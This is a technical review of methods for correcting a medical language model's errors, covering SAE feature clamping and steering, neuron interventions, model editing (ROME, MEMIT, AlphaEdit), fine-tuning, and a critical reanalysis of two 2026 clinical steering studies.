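Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, used conditional clamping to stop Gemma 2 2B from answering questions about dangerous biology. They measured how often each feature was active on hazardous and on safe biology texts, discarded those active on more than about one in 10,000 tokens of the safe texts, and ranked the rest by how often they were active on the hazardous ones. In the version that suppressed the most answers, whenever any of the ten top-ranked features exceeded the threshold, the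 software left those ten unchanged and set a different feature to −500. That feature's automatically generated label linked it to refusal.

Accuracy on the hazardous questions fell from 58.6% to 27.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions also fell, from 57.1% to 53.5%, so the trigger did some damage outside hazardous biology. A milder version, which clamped the five top features themselves, reduced accuracy to 29.9% on the hazardous questions and 55.2% on general knowledge. A rival method, which retrains the model to scramble its activations on hazardous text, reduced accuracy on the hazardous questions to 31.5% and kept general knowledge intact, at 58.3%.

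Suppressing an answer is easier than correcting one. When Khoriaty and colleagues attacked the model with text designed to extract hazardous answers, it produced gibberish. Gibberish may be an acceptable response to a question about bioweapons, but a patient asking a medical question needs a sensible reply.

The clinic might steer towards urgency only when, for example, a pregnancy feature and a pain feature are both active. Messages about rashes and sore knees would then mostly be unaffected. But this condition is itself a small classifier, with misses and false alarms. It also doesn't make the steering more precise on the messages that trigger it, so the model might be steered as strongly towards urgency for a pregnant patient with ordinary backache as for one with a serious complication.

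### Models that recover from steering

Models sometimes get back on topic while the steering is still on. McKenzie and colleagues asked five models questions such as how to calculate a probability, while boosting an SAE feature unrelated to the question. In one case, with a feature for human body positions boosted, Llama 3.3 70B began by explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down, broke off with "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started again. The second attempt was much better, though it contained a stray reference to a law of optics.

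Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of its steered answers and improved in 3.8%. The four smaller models improved in fewer than 1% of theirs. No model restarted in the 7,892 trials without steering. The count includes only explicit restarts, so it leaves out answers that drifted back to the subject without comment.

Much of the effect seems to come from the model reacting to the odd text it has already produced, though it may also detect interference with its activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered model the off-topic opening of an answer to continue, it restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases. The reaction to odd text doesn't explain everything, since on-topic text accounted for only about half of the improvement after a restart. *LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviews a year of research on whether models notice concepts that researchers inject into their activations. Shiller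 calls the results "fairly messy" and thinks other factors explain much of the apparent self-awareness.

McKenzie and colleagues also found 26 features associated with these recoveries. Clamping them all to zero cut the share of answers with a restart from 7.4% to 5.5%, while clamping random features did not reduce it. A sentence in the prompt telling the model to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off-topic had a much larger effect, raising the share to 31.7%.

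A repair would steer the model towards something relevant, such as urgency in a message about chest pain, so it should cause fewer restarts than steering towards an unrelated feature such as body positions. A long reply could still begin with "go to the emergency department" and end by suggesting an appointment next week, so engineers should score the whole reply. They should also test with the clinic's own prompt, because an instruction to stay on track might weaken the repair. If the model outputs only a single word, such as "emergency", there is no later text to contradict it.

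### Individual neurons as an alternative to features

Researchers train autoencoders because the model's own units, called neurons, long seemed too muddled to interpret. Each layer has a block of neurons called a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Each neuron computes a number, multiplies it by a fixed vector, and adds the result to the residual stream. A neuron therefore has the same form as an SAE feature, a value times a direction. Engineers can clamp it without training an autoencoder or correcting for reconstruction error. They can also switch it off permanently by setting its row of the output matrix to zero.

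Several studies from 2026 suggest that neurons mix unrelated concepts less than researchers had thought. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that MLP neurons provide as sparse a set of features as autoencoders do. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that researchers misread the classic examples of neurons that mix unrelated concepts, because many of these neurons had grown from one concept into related ones. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. He presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and the figure depends on how much weight one gives to weak activations and on what counts as one job.

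In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to zero, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. This model may be a favourable case because it consists of many sub-networks and uses only some of them for each token. In a reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9% increase in error. The largest Gemma 3 model needed a smaller share of its neurons on each token than the smallest (21.5% compared with 37.9%), but about twenty times as many neurons, which leaves engineers with more candidates to search through.

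A repair depends more on what a neuron adds to the residual stream than on what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases sampled. However, a neuron may still add the same thing for unrelated reasons. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B promotes the word "John" both when the subject is John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is the writer of the fourth Gospel. Switching the neuron off to correct an error about one could disturb answers about the other, so neuron edits, like feature edits, may need conditions on when they apply.

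In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used the vectors that neurons write to the stream as steering vectors. These vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did, but neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text. A clinic whose model has no public autoencoder could therefore start with neurons. Neurons look less promising for correcting a single fact, because Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many of them to make a model get a fact wrong.

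## How do model editing and fine-tuning work?

Model editing calculates a change to a few weight matrices, while fine-tuning changes weights through many small training steps. The two methods are mathematically similar, and some of the strongest editing results since 2025 have come from fine-tuning a single matrix, although editing researchers had long dismissed fine-tuning as a weak way to replace facts.

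### Finding a fact in the weights

ROME (rank-one model editing), the starting point for many later methods, came from an attempt to find where a model stores facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and recorded its activations. They ran the model again with random noise added to the subject's name, which made it less likely to answer "Seattle". In further runs, they kept the noise but restored one original activation at a time, at a single layer and token, and measured how much of the answer's probability returned.

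Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activation at layer 15, on the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. The MLPs accounted for most of this effect. Restoring a single MLP's contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject once the model has processed its name.

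### Replacing one value

ROME treats an MLP's output matrix *W* as a store. The neurons' activations at the end of the subject's name are the key *k*, and the product *Wk*, which the MLP adds to the residual stream, is the value. It carries what the model recalls about the subject. (Editing papers put the matrix first, so *Wk* is the same product as *aW* above, with the rows and columns of *W* swapped.)

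To correct a fact about a drug, engineers first compute the drug's key by putting about 50 short random texts, one at a time, in front of its name and averaging the neurons' activations at the name's last token. Next they replace the MLP's output with a value, whose numbers they adjust step by step until the model gives the corrected answer. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "[drug] is a" close to the original, so that the model still treats the drug as a drug.

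Only then do they change the weights:

*W′* = *W* + (*v* − *Wk*)(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ ÷ ((*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ*k*)

Here *v* is the new value the engineers want, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The first bracket is the difference between *v* and the value the matrix now gives. Multiplying a column by a row produces a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of the same row. *C* describes the directions in which the model's keys usually lie, and Meng and colleagues estimated it from Wikipedia text. Among all matrices that return exactly *v* for the key *k*, the edited matrix changes the values of existing keys least, measured by total squared error.

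Suppose *W* and *C* are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, so *W* returns every key unchanged. The key is (1, 0) and the new value is (0, 1). The gap is (−1, 1), and the formula adds these two numbers to the first column of *W*. The edited matrix has rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), and it returns the new value (0, 1) for the key (1, 0).

An unrelated subject whose key is (0, 1), at right angles to the edited key, still gets (0, 1). A related subject with the key (0.8, 0.6) used to get (0.8, 0.6) but now gets (0, 1.4), because its key overlaps the edited key by 0.8 and it therefore receives 80% of the change.

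The matrix *C* moves this leakage towards directions that few keys use. If most existing keys lay along the first direction, so that *C* had 4 and 1 on its diagonal, an edit to the key (0.8, 0.6) would pass on 38% of its change to the key (1, 0), instead of 80%. The rarer key (0, 1) would receive 115% of the change, instead of 60%.

Edits to real models change neighbouring facts in the same way. Baghel, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing*, describe an edit that makes Honda the producer of the iPad and also changes the answer for the iPhone 11. To prevent this, they include one such neighbour, with its correct answer, in the search for the new value. This reduced unwanted changes to neighbouring facts by up to 6 percentage points.

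Other facts about the same subject are at greater risk, because the key comes from the subject's name and changes little from question to question. In *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three models edited with MEMIT, a successor to ROME. The models rated the new answer above the correct one in 70% to 75% of cases when the question was about a different fact about the edited subject, and in 18% to 21% when it was about the same kind of fact about a different subject. A clinic that edited its model to treat a drug as unsafe in late pregnancy would therefore need to check the model's answers about the drug's dose and its use in children.

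### Editing many facts at once

ROME changes one fact at a time. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, calculates one change for a whole batch:

Δ = *RK₁*ᵀ(*C₀* + *K₁K₁*ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of *K₁* are the keys of the new facts, and the columns of *R* are the differences between their new and current values. *C₀* is the average of *kk*ᵀ over existing keys, multiplied by a weight, typically 15,000, that controls how strongly old knowledge is protected. The formula minimises the combined squared error on new and old facts. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME and MEMIT have the same objective, but ROME requires the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows an approximation.

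In the same two-number example with *C₀* set to the identity, MEMIT moves the output for the edited key only halfway to its new value, and the output for the related key also changes less.

| Key | Original value | After ROME | After MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), edited | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| (0, 1), unrelated | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.8, 0.6), related | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1.4) | (0.4, 1) |

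MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six of them in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues used it to insert 10,000 facts from ZsRE, a set of questions and answers, into that model. The model then answered 96.7% of the questions correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. After 10,000 successive ROME edits, it answered 21.0% correctly, and its accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%. With plain fine-tuning, it answered 69.6% correctly. The researchers suggested that fine-tuning did better than ROME because it optimised all the facts together. Other editing researchers took up this observation three years later.

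### Confining an edit to unused directions

In *AlphaEdit*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tried to protect existing knowledge by keeping edits out of the directions it uses. They collected the keys *K₀* of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and found the main directions of *K₀K₀*ᵀ, along with a number for each, its eigenvalue, that shows how strongly the keys extend along it. They discarded every direction with an eigenvalue above 0.01. A matrix *P* projects onto the remaining directions, and the change becomes:

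Δ = *RK₁*ᵀ*P*(*KₚKₚ*ᵀ*P* + *K₁K₁*ᵀ*P* + *I*)⁻¹

*Kₚ* holds the keys of earlier edits, which the formula also protects. The identity matrix *I* comes from a penalty on large changes. If the remaining directions contained no part of the existing keys, Δ*K₀* would be zero and the edit would not change any of their values.

This protection also limits the edits AlphaEdit can make. If all existing keys lay along (0, 1), AlphaEdit would preserve the value of that key but could not correct it. An edit to the key (0.6, 0.8) could use only the first component, 0.6. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) makes the same point about real models, in which projection can weaken an edit whose key overlaps heavily with existing ones.

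Fang and colleagues found that after 2,000 CounterFact edits, Llama 3 8B gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) reports almost the same figure for AlphaEdit. It also reports that AlphaEdit's performance was stable up to 3,000 edits but declined after about 5,000, and that its advantage was inconsistent across newer models.

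Two other studies help explain the limit. *BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that existing keys usually extend at least slightly in every direction, so there is no unused space. Each edit disturbs old knowledge a little, and across 2,000 edits the disturbance often exceeded that of MEMIT. *FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the standard cut-off removes only a few dozen directions. Switching the projection off hardly affected the results, whereas weakening the penalty on large changes made performance collapse. AlphaEdit therefore seems to work mostly by keeping its changes small. Lowering the cut-off to remove more directions protected neighbouring facts better, but more edits failed.

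### Three kinds of training

Fine-tuning needs no subject or key, so engineers can use it on errors that aren't single facts, such as a tendency to miss emergencies. They choose a loss, a number that measures how bad the model's output is, and training repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

Supervised fine-tuning uses messages paired with the right answers. For a message *x* and an answer of *T* tokens, *y₁* to *y_T*, the loss is:

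*L* = −(1/*T*) Σ log *p*(*yₜ* | *x*, *y₁* … *yₜ₋₁*)

If the model gives the correct word "emergency" a probability of 10%, the loss for that word is 2.3, and at 90% it is 0.1. *KLOD* points out two drawbacks of this loss for a narrow repair. The loss keeps falling as the probability approaches 100%, so training keeps raising the probability after it is high enough. The loss also doesn't constrain how the remaining probability is divided among other words, so their relative chances can drift.

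Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same message, one better and one worse. The clinic could pair a nurse's reply to a missed emergency with the model's own wrong reply. A common method, direct preference optimisation, compares the model being trained, *p*, with a frozen copy of the original, *p₀*:

*L* = −log σ(β[log(*p*(*y*⁺)/*p₀*(*y*⁺)) − log(*p*(*y*⁻)/*p₀*(*y*⁻))])

Here *y*⁺ is the better answer, *y*⁻ is the worse one, and both probabilities are conditional on the message. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the setting β controls how strongly the loss responds to departures from the original model. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two terms, it can fall even when the better answer becomes less likely, as long as the worse answer's probability falls faster. Engineers can counter this by adding the supervised loss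 on the better answer.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and a scoring rule gives each one a reward. Training raises the average reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model:

*J* = average reward − β × (divergence from the original model)

The clinic would need labelled messages but no written replies. It could give a reward of 0 for a correct decision, −1 for a false alarm and −10 for a missed emergency. The best policy would be to flag any message with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being an emergency, the threshold calculated earlier for those penalties. Rewarding the model only for catching emergencies would teach it to flag everything.

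Reinforcement learning also depends on the model sometimes getting the answer right. If the model flags a certain kind of emergency once in 100 attempts and training samples eight answers per message, about 92% of the messages describing that emergency will produce no correct answer to reinforce. Supervised training on a few examples can make correct answers frequent enough for reinforcement learning to work.

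### How many weights to train

LoRA replaces a matrix *W* with *W* + *BA* and trains only the thin matrices *B* and *A*. For a 3,584 × 3,584 matrix, full fine-tuning adjusts 12.8 million numbers, while LoRA with rank 8 adjusts 57,344, or about 0.4% as many. This saves memory and restricts the form the change can take.

Another option is to train one layer, or one matrix in it, and freeze the rest. *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with full fine-tuning on 3,000 ZsRE facts. Its capability score is the average accuracy on five tests of general knowledge, question answering, sentiment, translation and school mathematics. Generalisation is the percentage of rephrased questions answered correctly.

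| Model | Capability before | Capability after full / local training | Generalisation after full / local training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 57.3 | 40.4 / 56.0 | 87.6 / 79.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 44.8 | 16.1 / 41.4 | 87.4 / 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.5 | 59.1 / 60.8 | 84.7 / 75.7 |

Full fine-tuning generalised better on all three models but badly damaged two of them. Local training may be less suitable when a model must learn a whole field. In *Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026), training only one layer improved the model on each of three specialist collections, but less than ordinary supervised fine-tuning did.

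To limit forgetting, engineers can mix old examples into the training data and minimise the two losses together:

*L* = *L*(corrections) + μ*L*(old examples)

For the clinic, the old examples would include emergencies the model already catches, harmless messages about rashes and sore knees, and some general tasks. A larger μ better preserves the model's behaviour on these examples but slows the correction, and behaviour they don't represent can still get worse.

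Penalising changes in the model's predictions can help preserve unrelated predictions without using old examples. The method in *KLOD* stops training on a word once its probability reaches 85%. It also penalises changes in the relative probabilities of the other words and in the model's predictions within the prompt. After 3,000 CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B, locality (unchanged predictions on unrelated prompts) was 44.8% with the penalties and 2.0% without them, but generalisation was lower with them (47.4% versus 61.7%).

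### Why the order of training matters

Fine-tuning got its poor reputation in model editing largely because of the order in which researchers presented the corrections. Yang, Tang and colleagues found that existing editing code typically trained the model on one correction until the model had learned it, then moved to the next and never went back. Ordinary fine-tuning instead goes through the whole set of corrections many times, in a new order each time.

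FT-M fine-tunes selected MLP weights on the whole answer. In a test on LLaMA-3-8B with 1,000 ZsRE facts, changing only the training order raised the share of corrections the model had learned by the end from 75.3% to 99.7%, and generalisation from 67.2% to 91.8%. Both runs updated the weights after every example, so larger batches did not contribute to the gain.

In the one-at-a-time runs, later corrections overwrote earlier ones. Yang, Tang and colleagues divided the 1,000 corrections into five groups of 200. After training on all five in turn, the model got 96% of the last group right but only 51% of the first. With repeated passes over the full set, all five groups ended at 97% or higher.

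The two-number matrix shows how this happens. The first edit gave the key (1, 0) the value (0, 1) but disturbed the related key (0.8, 0.6). A second edit with the ROME formula can restore the related key's old value exactly, but the key (1, 0) then returns (0.64, 0.36), which undoes 64% of the first edit. If engineers keep alternating between the two edits, the remaining error shrinks by 36% each round and is about 1% of the original gap after ten rounds.

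With repeated passes, the capability of the model trained with FT-M rose only from 28.3 to 39.3, compared with 57.3 before any edits. Updates based on one example at a time are erratic, so Yang, Tang and colleagues next averaged the updates over small batches. This recovered much more of the lost capability but slightly reduced generalisation. One method, which trained only on the last token of each answer, stayed at 0% even with the better order.

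A clinic that has already collected the emergencies its model missed can fine-tune the model on all of them together. Yang, Tang and colleagues suggest adding any later cases to the set and training again, either immediately or after a small batch has built up. Some published comparisons still follow the older practice of fine-tuning in successive steps. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) trains a new LoRA module at each editing step, merges it into the model and reports that fine-tuning degrades rapidly. That result is poor evidence about training on all the corrections together.

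### Fine-tuning one matrix at scale

Yang, Tang and colleagues combined repeated passes, small batches and local training in LocFT-BF. To choose what to train, they tested 160 locations in LLaMA-3-8B, five in each of its 32 layers. Almost any of them could learn the corrections, so the place where a model recalls a fact need not be the best place to change it. The locations differed more in how well the corrections generalised and how much of the model's capability was preserved. For this model, the researchers chose the MLP output matrix in layer 22.

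After 3,000 ZsRE corrections with LocFT-BF, LLaMA-3-8B gave the new answer to 99.0% of the original questions and 75.8% of rephrased ones. Its capability score fell from 57.3 to 57.0. With AlphaEdit, the model gave the new answer to 64.5% of the original questions and 40.6% of the rephrased ones, and its capability score fell to 54.7. AlphaEdit took about 12 seconds per correction, while LocFT-BF took 0.3 seconds.

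On CounterFact, LocFT-BF correctly answered only 33.2% of the reworded prompts, which put irrelevant text before the question. Adding five versions of each correction with random opening text raised the score to 50.9%. This is a reason for the clinic to include several wordings of each message in the training data.

In the largest test, the researchers made 100,000 ZsRE corrections to Qwen2.5-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters. The model learned 99.8% of them and answered 57.6% of the rephrased questions correctly, while its capability score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

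These success rates come from a demanding test in which the model had to write the answer itself. Many editing studies use teacher forcing, where the scoring program supplies the correct answer so far at each step and checks only whether the model predicts the next token. *KLOD* used both methods on Llama 3 8B after 3,000 CounterFact edits. AlphaEdit scored 80.3% with teacher forcing and 66.6% on a sample of 500 answers that the model wrote unaided. LocFT-BF scored 99.8% both ways.

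The evidence on side effects is less reassuring. Yang, Tang and colleagues measured capability instead of locality, the share of predictions on unrelated prompts that stay unchanged. A model can do well on general tests while many of its other answers change. In *KLOD*'s run of the published LocFT-BF code on 3,000 ZsRE facts, Llama 3 8B's capability stayed at 62.1, but its locality was only 51.2%. On CounterFact, locality was 1.9% and capability fell to 41.9. The original paper found almost no loss of capability on CounterFact, and the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. After 150,000 ZsRE edits, locality fell to roughly 30%.

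### Where editing and fine-tuning overlap

LocFT-BF uses fine-tuning to edit models, and in LLaMA-3-8B it changes the same type of matrix as ROME. ROME, in turn, finds the new value by gradient descent on nearly the same loss as supervised fine-tuning. Its change to the weights is a column times a row, which is the form of a rank-one LoRA update.

A plain training step has a similar structure. For one token, it changes the output matrix by a column times the row *k*ᵀ, so it also changes the outputs for other keys in proportion to their overlap with *k*, as in the ROME example when *C* is the identity. MEMIT's *C₀* and old examples in fine-tuning both penalize changes to existing answers. A comparison between "editing" and "fine-tuning" may therefore reflect which weights the researchers changed, how they protected existing answers, or whether they trained on the corrections together.

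Unlike fine-tuning, model editing still needs a named subject. A clinic with a list of wrong drug facts could use MEMIT or local fine-tuning. But the message "baby hasn't really moved since yesterday" contains no named subject with a wrong value attached, so ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit have no obvious key to edit. Fine-tuning needs only the message and the right decision.

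## Have feature and steering interventions corrected real clinical errors?

Steering can change what a model writes about, but clinical use requires it to correct wrong decisions without changing right ones. Two studies from 2026 tested this on medical errors and reached different conclusions. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu and colleagues found that feature clamping and steering left about three quarters or more of the missed hazards uncorrected. In *Universal Boosts, Specific Suppressors*, Nooralahzadeh, Gundersen and colleagues used SAE features to raise the quality scores of chest X-ray reports from three models. Both studies used only open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters.

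### A test on 144 hazards

Basu and colleagues tested the models on 400 short cases. A physician wrote 200 of them, of which 132 were hazards. The other 200 were real messages from Medicaid patients, of which 12 were hazards. Each model answered in free text, and a program counted a hazard as caught if the answer contained a phrase such as "call 911" or "contact your provider". Qwen 2.5 7B caught 65 of the 144 hazards. Steerling-8B, a model that routes its computation through a layer of 33,732 named medical concepts, caught 51.

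The researchers then tried to correct the misses. On Steerling, they reset the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. On Qwen, they clamped 20 SAE features at layer 14 to their average values on caught hazards. They also steered Qwen with the difference between its average activations on caught and missed hazards. The paper presents this as two methods, "activation patching" at layer 22 and steering with a "truthfulness separator vector" at layer 23, but they differ mainly in the layer and the strengths tested.

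| Intervention | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling: hazard concepts set to 0 | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | −8 |
| Steerling: random concepts set to 0 | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 | −3 |
| Qwen: SAE features clamped | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: activation patching, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | +11 |
| Qwen: steering vector, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 0 |
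| Qwen: steering vector, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | +15 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 | 0 |
| Qwen: random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 | −6 |

The Steerling rows cover only the physician-written cases. On these, concept steering did no better than changing random concepts, and its best setting switched the hazard concepts off, even though the aim was to make the model notice hazards. The corrections therefore probably came from disturbing the model in general. The concepts were also barely active in Steerling, with 99.92% of their activations below 0.01, and the chosen concepts were almost equally active on caught and missed hazards.

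In the best result for Qwen, detections rose from 65 to 80 of the 144 hazards (45% to 56%). Basu and colleagues conclude that current methods correct a minority of errors at best, and they suggest that steering activations has fundamental limits. Their results support the first conclusion, but the second depends on how much relevant knowledge the model already contained and whether each method had a fair test.

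### How large was the gap between knowledge and answers?

The case for a fundamental limit starts with the probe's AUROC of 98.2%. Basu and colleagues subtract from this the 45.1% of hazards that Qwen's answers caught, and call the result a 53-point gap between the model's knowledge and its actions. But AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks cases with hazards above cases without them, so a high threshold for flagging hazards could produce a gap this large by itself.

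On the 400 cases, the probe had an accuracy of 96%, compared with 70% for Qwen's answers, a gap of 26 points.

Some of that gap comes from the scoring program. The prompt described the message as shared by a care coordinator, so the model often wrote about the patient in the third person. "Contact the patient's healthcare provider" didn't match "contact your provider", and the program scored the hazard as missed. With a better program, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73% and its misses fell from 79 to 39, so at least 40 of the errors that the interventions were supposed to correct were scoring mistakes.

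The probe also had an advantage over the model because it learned from the physicians' labels what counted as a hazard. Of the 144 hazards, 37 involved privacy or whether a patient was taking a prescription as directed. The model's prompt asked about any "clinical hazard requiring action" and did not mention either.

The probe's score may partly reflect where the cases came from. Physician-written cases supplied 92% of the hazards but only 27% of the harmless cases. A classifier that recognised the physician's style, and knew nothing about medicine, would have this AUROC:

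(1 + 132/144 − 68/256) ÷ 2 = 0.83

Basu and colleagues give no separate probe results for the two sets, but the probe got only 15 of the 400 cases wrong overall. Even if all 15 errors were on physician-written cases, it classified 92.5% of that set correctly. Calling every case a hazard would score 66%, so the probe must have learned something besides which set a case came from. The overall accuracy doesn't show whether the probe can detect hazards in real messages, because it could have missed all 12 of them and still got only 15 cases wrong.

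The probe may have learned little more than vocabulary. A probe on layer 0, before most of the model's processing, already scored 0.96. The researchers averaged the activations over all the tokens in a message, so the probe's input at that layer was close to a list of the words used.

The oncology study by Zhang and colleagues avoided some of these problems by counting individual decisions, and it found a gap of 3.1% to 9.1%, far smaller than 53 points. They treat this gap as an upper limit on how much training with better rewards could improve performance without adding medical knowledge.

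### Why the clamping result is weak evidence

Basu and colleagues clamped SAE features at the normal setting, at double that setting and with randomly chosen features, and no decision changed. They infer that later layers compensated for the change, but later layers don't always do so. In *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, Ahsan and Wallace (2025) boosted one feature, active on mentions of Black identity, at one middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The share of patients whom the model judged at risk of becoming belligerent rose by 80 percentage points.

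A result of exactly zero is also suspicious because adding a random direction at strength 1 changed 14 of Qwen's decisions, so some cases were close enough to the decision threshold for a small disturbance to change them. According to the paper, the clamped features also went through the autoencoder's decoder to rebuild the activation, which normally disturbs a model even with no clamp. When Nooralahzadeh and colleagues blended rebuilt activations into a radiology model, its reports deteriorated sharply once the rebuilt activations made up a quarter of the blend. Perfect compensation could explain Basu and colleagues' zeros, but a software fault that stopped the clamp from reaching the model would also produce them.

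The autoencoder was poor as well. Basu and colleagues trained it on only 62,662 activations, all from the 400 test cases, and about 1,455 of its 16,384 features were active on an average token, compared with the 64 allowed in the radiology autoencoders. When so many features combine to represent one activation, each contributes little, so clamping 20 of them may barely change the total. Public autoencoders for Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on 500 million activations, had been available since 2025, but Basu and colleagues write that they trained their own because no ready-made one existed.

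The way they chose features added to the difficulty. They found 3,695 features, more than a fifth of the dictionary, whose activation differed between hazards and harmless cases. Many of these may have reflected differences between how physicians and patients write. Features that respond to hazards could also have been active already on the hazards the model missed, in which case clamping them to their usual value for caught hazards would change little.

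### What did the steering vector correct?

The steering vector did better than chance at higher strengths. At strength 5, it gained 10 detections overall, while a random direction lost 6. Computing time ran out before a random direction could be tested at strength 10. The highest strength gave the best result, so a higher one might have corrected more.

The correction rate of 24% would probably be lower on new messages, because Basu and colleagues tested the vector on the same 144 cases they had calculated it from (65 caught and 79 missed hazards). They also compared strengths on those cases. A vector of 3,584 numbers calculated from 144 examples will partly reflect chance patterns in those examples. For concept steering, the researchers avoided this problem by choosing the concepts for each case using only the other cases.

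The faulty answer-reading program makes the vector harder to interpret. In at least half of the "missed" hazards used to calculate the vector, the model had recommended action in words the program didn't recognise. The vector could therefore partly capture a difference in phrasing. If it led the model to write "your provider" instead of "the patient's provider", the program would record a correction. Basu and colleagues reply that the program didn't bias the comparison because it treated steered and unsteered answers alike. But the program's own labels determined the vector's direction, and their reply would be reasonable only for an intervention unrelated to those labels. Basu and colleagues rescored only the unsteered answers with the better program.

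The model also generated its answers differently, sampling randomly for the baseline but always choosing the most probable next token in the steering runs. If the researchers compared the two, as the identical totals of 65 and 79 suggest, some borderline decisions would have changed without any steering. This might explain why weak steering and weak random directions corrected and disrupted equal numbers of cases.

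The paper gives no count of false alarms under steering. Before steering, Qwen flagged 40 of the 256 harmless cases. The steering vector pointed partly in the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases (cosine similarity 0.50), so it probably made the model more likely to flag both kinds of case. Qwen missed 9 hazards among the 200 real messages, and correcting 24% of those misses would catch about two more hazards. If steering also flagged another 8% of the 188 harmless messages, the clinic would get about 15 new false alarms in exchange.

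Basu and colleagues did not fine-tune either model, and they tried a more safety-focused prompt only on Steerling. They suggest that training might succeed where steering failed. They also suggest leaving the model unchanged and using the probe as a separate monitor that sends suspicious cases to a person. For the reasons above, the probe would first need to be tested on real messages.

### Choosing features by their effect on errors

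Models that write reports from chest X-rays describe abnormalities that aren't there, leave out ones that are, and get locations or severity wrong. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues trained an autoencoder for each of several layers in such models, using reports on 3,000 X-rays, and then searched for features that affected these errors.

They first compared feature activations on the worst and best quarters of the reports and kept about 500 features per layer with the largest differences. This comparison showed only correlation. To test causation, they then set each remaining feature to zero, had the model write 100 reports again and counted the errors. A feature became a candidate for suppression if errors fell and for boosting if they rose.

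For the final intervention, the researchers set the harmful features to zero and doubled the helpful ones in four layers simultaneously. They added only the resulting difference to the model's activations. They chose the strength and the number of features on separate validation cases and ran the test set once.

The main outcome was GREEN, a score that a language model assigns by comparing each generated report with the radiologist's. On about 3,300 test X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, steering raised it from 27.7% to 28.8% for RadVLM, from 28.5% to 31.4% for LLaVA-Rad and from 22.3% to 24.9% for CheXOne. These gains are too consistent to be due to chance. CheXOne had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so steering could still improve a model after that kind of training.

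The same features and settings also raised RadVLM's score on IU-Xray, a collection from another institution, from 49.7% to 53.6%. This is better evidence of generalisation than Basu and colleagues have for their steering vector. But RadVLM's error counts did not always fall when its scores rose.

| Errors in RadVLM's reports | MIMIC-CXR, before → after | IU-Xray, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Missing finding | 7,888 → 7,234 | 6,498 → 5,648 |
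| False finding | 5,305 → 6,417 | 2,140 → 2,363 |
| Wrong location | 1,040 → 1,208 | 203 → 279 |
| Wrong severity | 881 → 953 | 310 → 245 |
| Comparison with earlier X-rays | 265 → 202 | 414 → 317 |
| Total | 15,379 → 16,014 | 9,565 → 8,852 |

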